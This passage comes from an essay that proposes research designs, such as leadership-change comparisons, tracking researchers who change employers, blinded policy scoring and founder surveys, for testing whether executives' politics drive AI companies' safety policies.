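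A small sample can also miss a real effect. If scores follow a bell curve and the two groups of companies differ by a full standard deviation, a large gap, a perfect split in the right direction appears only about 26% of the time. With a gap of 0.15 standard deviations, like the one between Democratic and Republican chief executives in the research on corporate social responsibility, it appears about 7% of the time, barely more often than by chance. The lack of a perfect split among six companies is therefore almost no evidence that politics doesn't matter.

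These calculations only estimate how likely a split is to arise by chance. If all three companies on the right also owned social networks, we couldn't tell whether politics or products explained a perfect split, even if it was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Designs that would do better

#### Watching a company change hands

When a company gets a new owner or chief executive, it keeps most of its customers and products, at least for a while. Comparing the company before and after the change therefore avoids many of the differences that spoil comparisons between companies. A second company that kept the same leader can show what would probably have happened anyway.

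For example, a company's model might refuse 30% of a fixed set of offensive requests before a new chief executive arrives, and the model that replaces it might refuse 18% a year later. If refusals at a similar company fall from 28% to 24% over the same year, the new leader might account for 8 points of the first company's 12-point fall, since the similar company's rate also fell by 4. Companies retire old models, so someone has to test the old model before the change, probably without knowing that the change is coming.

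The calculation assumes that the two companies would otherwise have changed in parallel, which might not hold if a government order affected one more than the other. A board that already wanted looser rules might also have hired a leader who agreed, in which case the rules would have changed under someone else too. A leader's sudden departure through illness provides a better test.

Even if a company's safety policy clearly changed because of a new leader, researchers would not know which of the leader's beliefs mattered. A new chief executive has opinions on technology as well as politics, and often brings in new managers and cuts the budget. Studies of hate speech on Twitter had this problem because Musk also dismissed much of the staff. To separate these effects, researchers would need to study several changes of leader, including some in which a conservative replaced a liberal with similar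 views on AI risk.

#### Following people who move

Researchers who change employers can help show whether a research interest comes from the person or the company. If someone who studied misalignment at OpenAI keeps doing so at Anthropic, the interest is probably their own. If people who join from several companies all turn to the same subject within a year, the new employer probably sets the agenda. Published papers and job titles would be enough for a rough study of these moves.

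To test for the influence of politics, a researcher could match the movers to the political donations they made before the move, then check whether donors to different parties shifted to different subjects while working for the same employer. Both groups would face the same customers, government pressure and company rules. This is probably the closest anyone can get to holding those factors constant without the companies' help.

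A study of people who move between AI companies would have serious weaknesses. People often move because they are unhappy with their employer's priorities, so movers aren't typical. Judging by the surveys and donation records, very few of them would be Republicans. The study would also provide little evidence about chief executives, who make many of the biggest decisions and seldom move to a competitor.

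#### Hiding the names

Anyone who knows that a document comes from Musk's company may read his opinions into it. Researchers could avoid this by removing dates and the names of companies, products and executives from safety policies before showing them to people with different political views. These readers would score each clause on, for example, how much it restricts speech or whether it binds the company to do anything.

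Raw agreement between readers can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Researchers often use a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two readers agree on 80% of clauses and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which is decent but not excellent. If left-wing and right-wing readers agree much less with each other than with their own side, the clauses themselves may be politically ambiguous.

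Researchers could then restore the dates and see whether companies changed their wording after the July 2025 order or after the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. If companies with very different leaders all made similar changes within a few months, government pressure would be a better explanation than ideology. But blind reading alone can't show what caused a change, and a company may not follow the policy it publishes. Some readers would also recognise a famous document whatever the researchers removed.

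#### Asking founders again

A new survey could repeat the 2017 questions on regulation and redistribution and add questions on AI and speech, which the 2017 survey lacked. Surveying the same founders would be best, because it would show who had changed their mind. Replies from 300 of the original 603 would be enough to detect a fairly small average shift, though founders who had moved right might be less willing to answer academics than they were in 2017.

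An experiment within the survey could directly test the influence of money and government. Each founder would read about an imaginary AI company deciding whether to keep a safety rule, such as a ban on domestic surveillance. The researchers would randomly vary whether the rule costs the company 1% or 20% of its revenue, whether a government customer objects to it, and whether the law requires it. If conservative and liberal founders gave different answers under the same conditions, their politics would be a plausible reason. If both groups abandoned the rule once it cost 20% of revenue, money would look more important.

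A founder loses nothing by saying that they would give up a fifth of an imaginary company's revenue, while Amodei had three days to decide and a real contract to lose. The survey would also reach hundreds of ordinary founders and perhaps none of the few people who run the leading AI companies. Its results would be most useful alongside records of what those few people did when they had money to lose.
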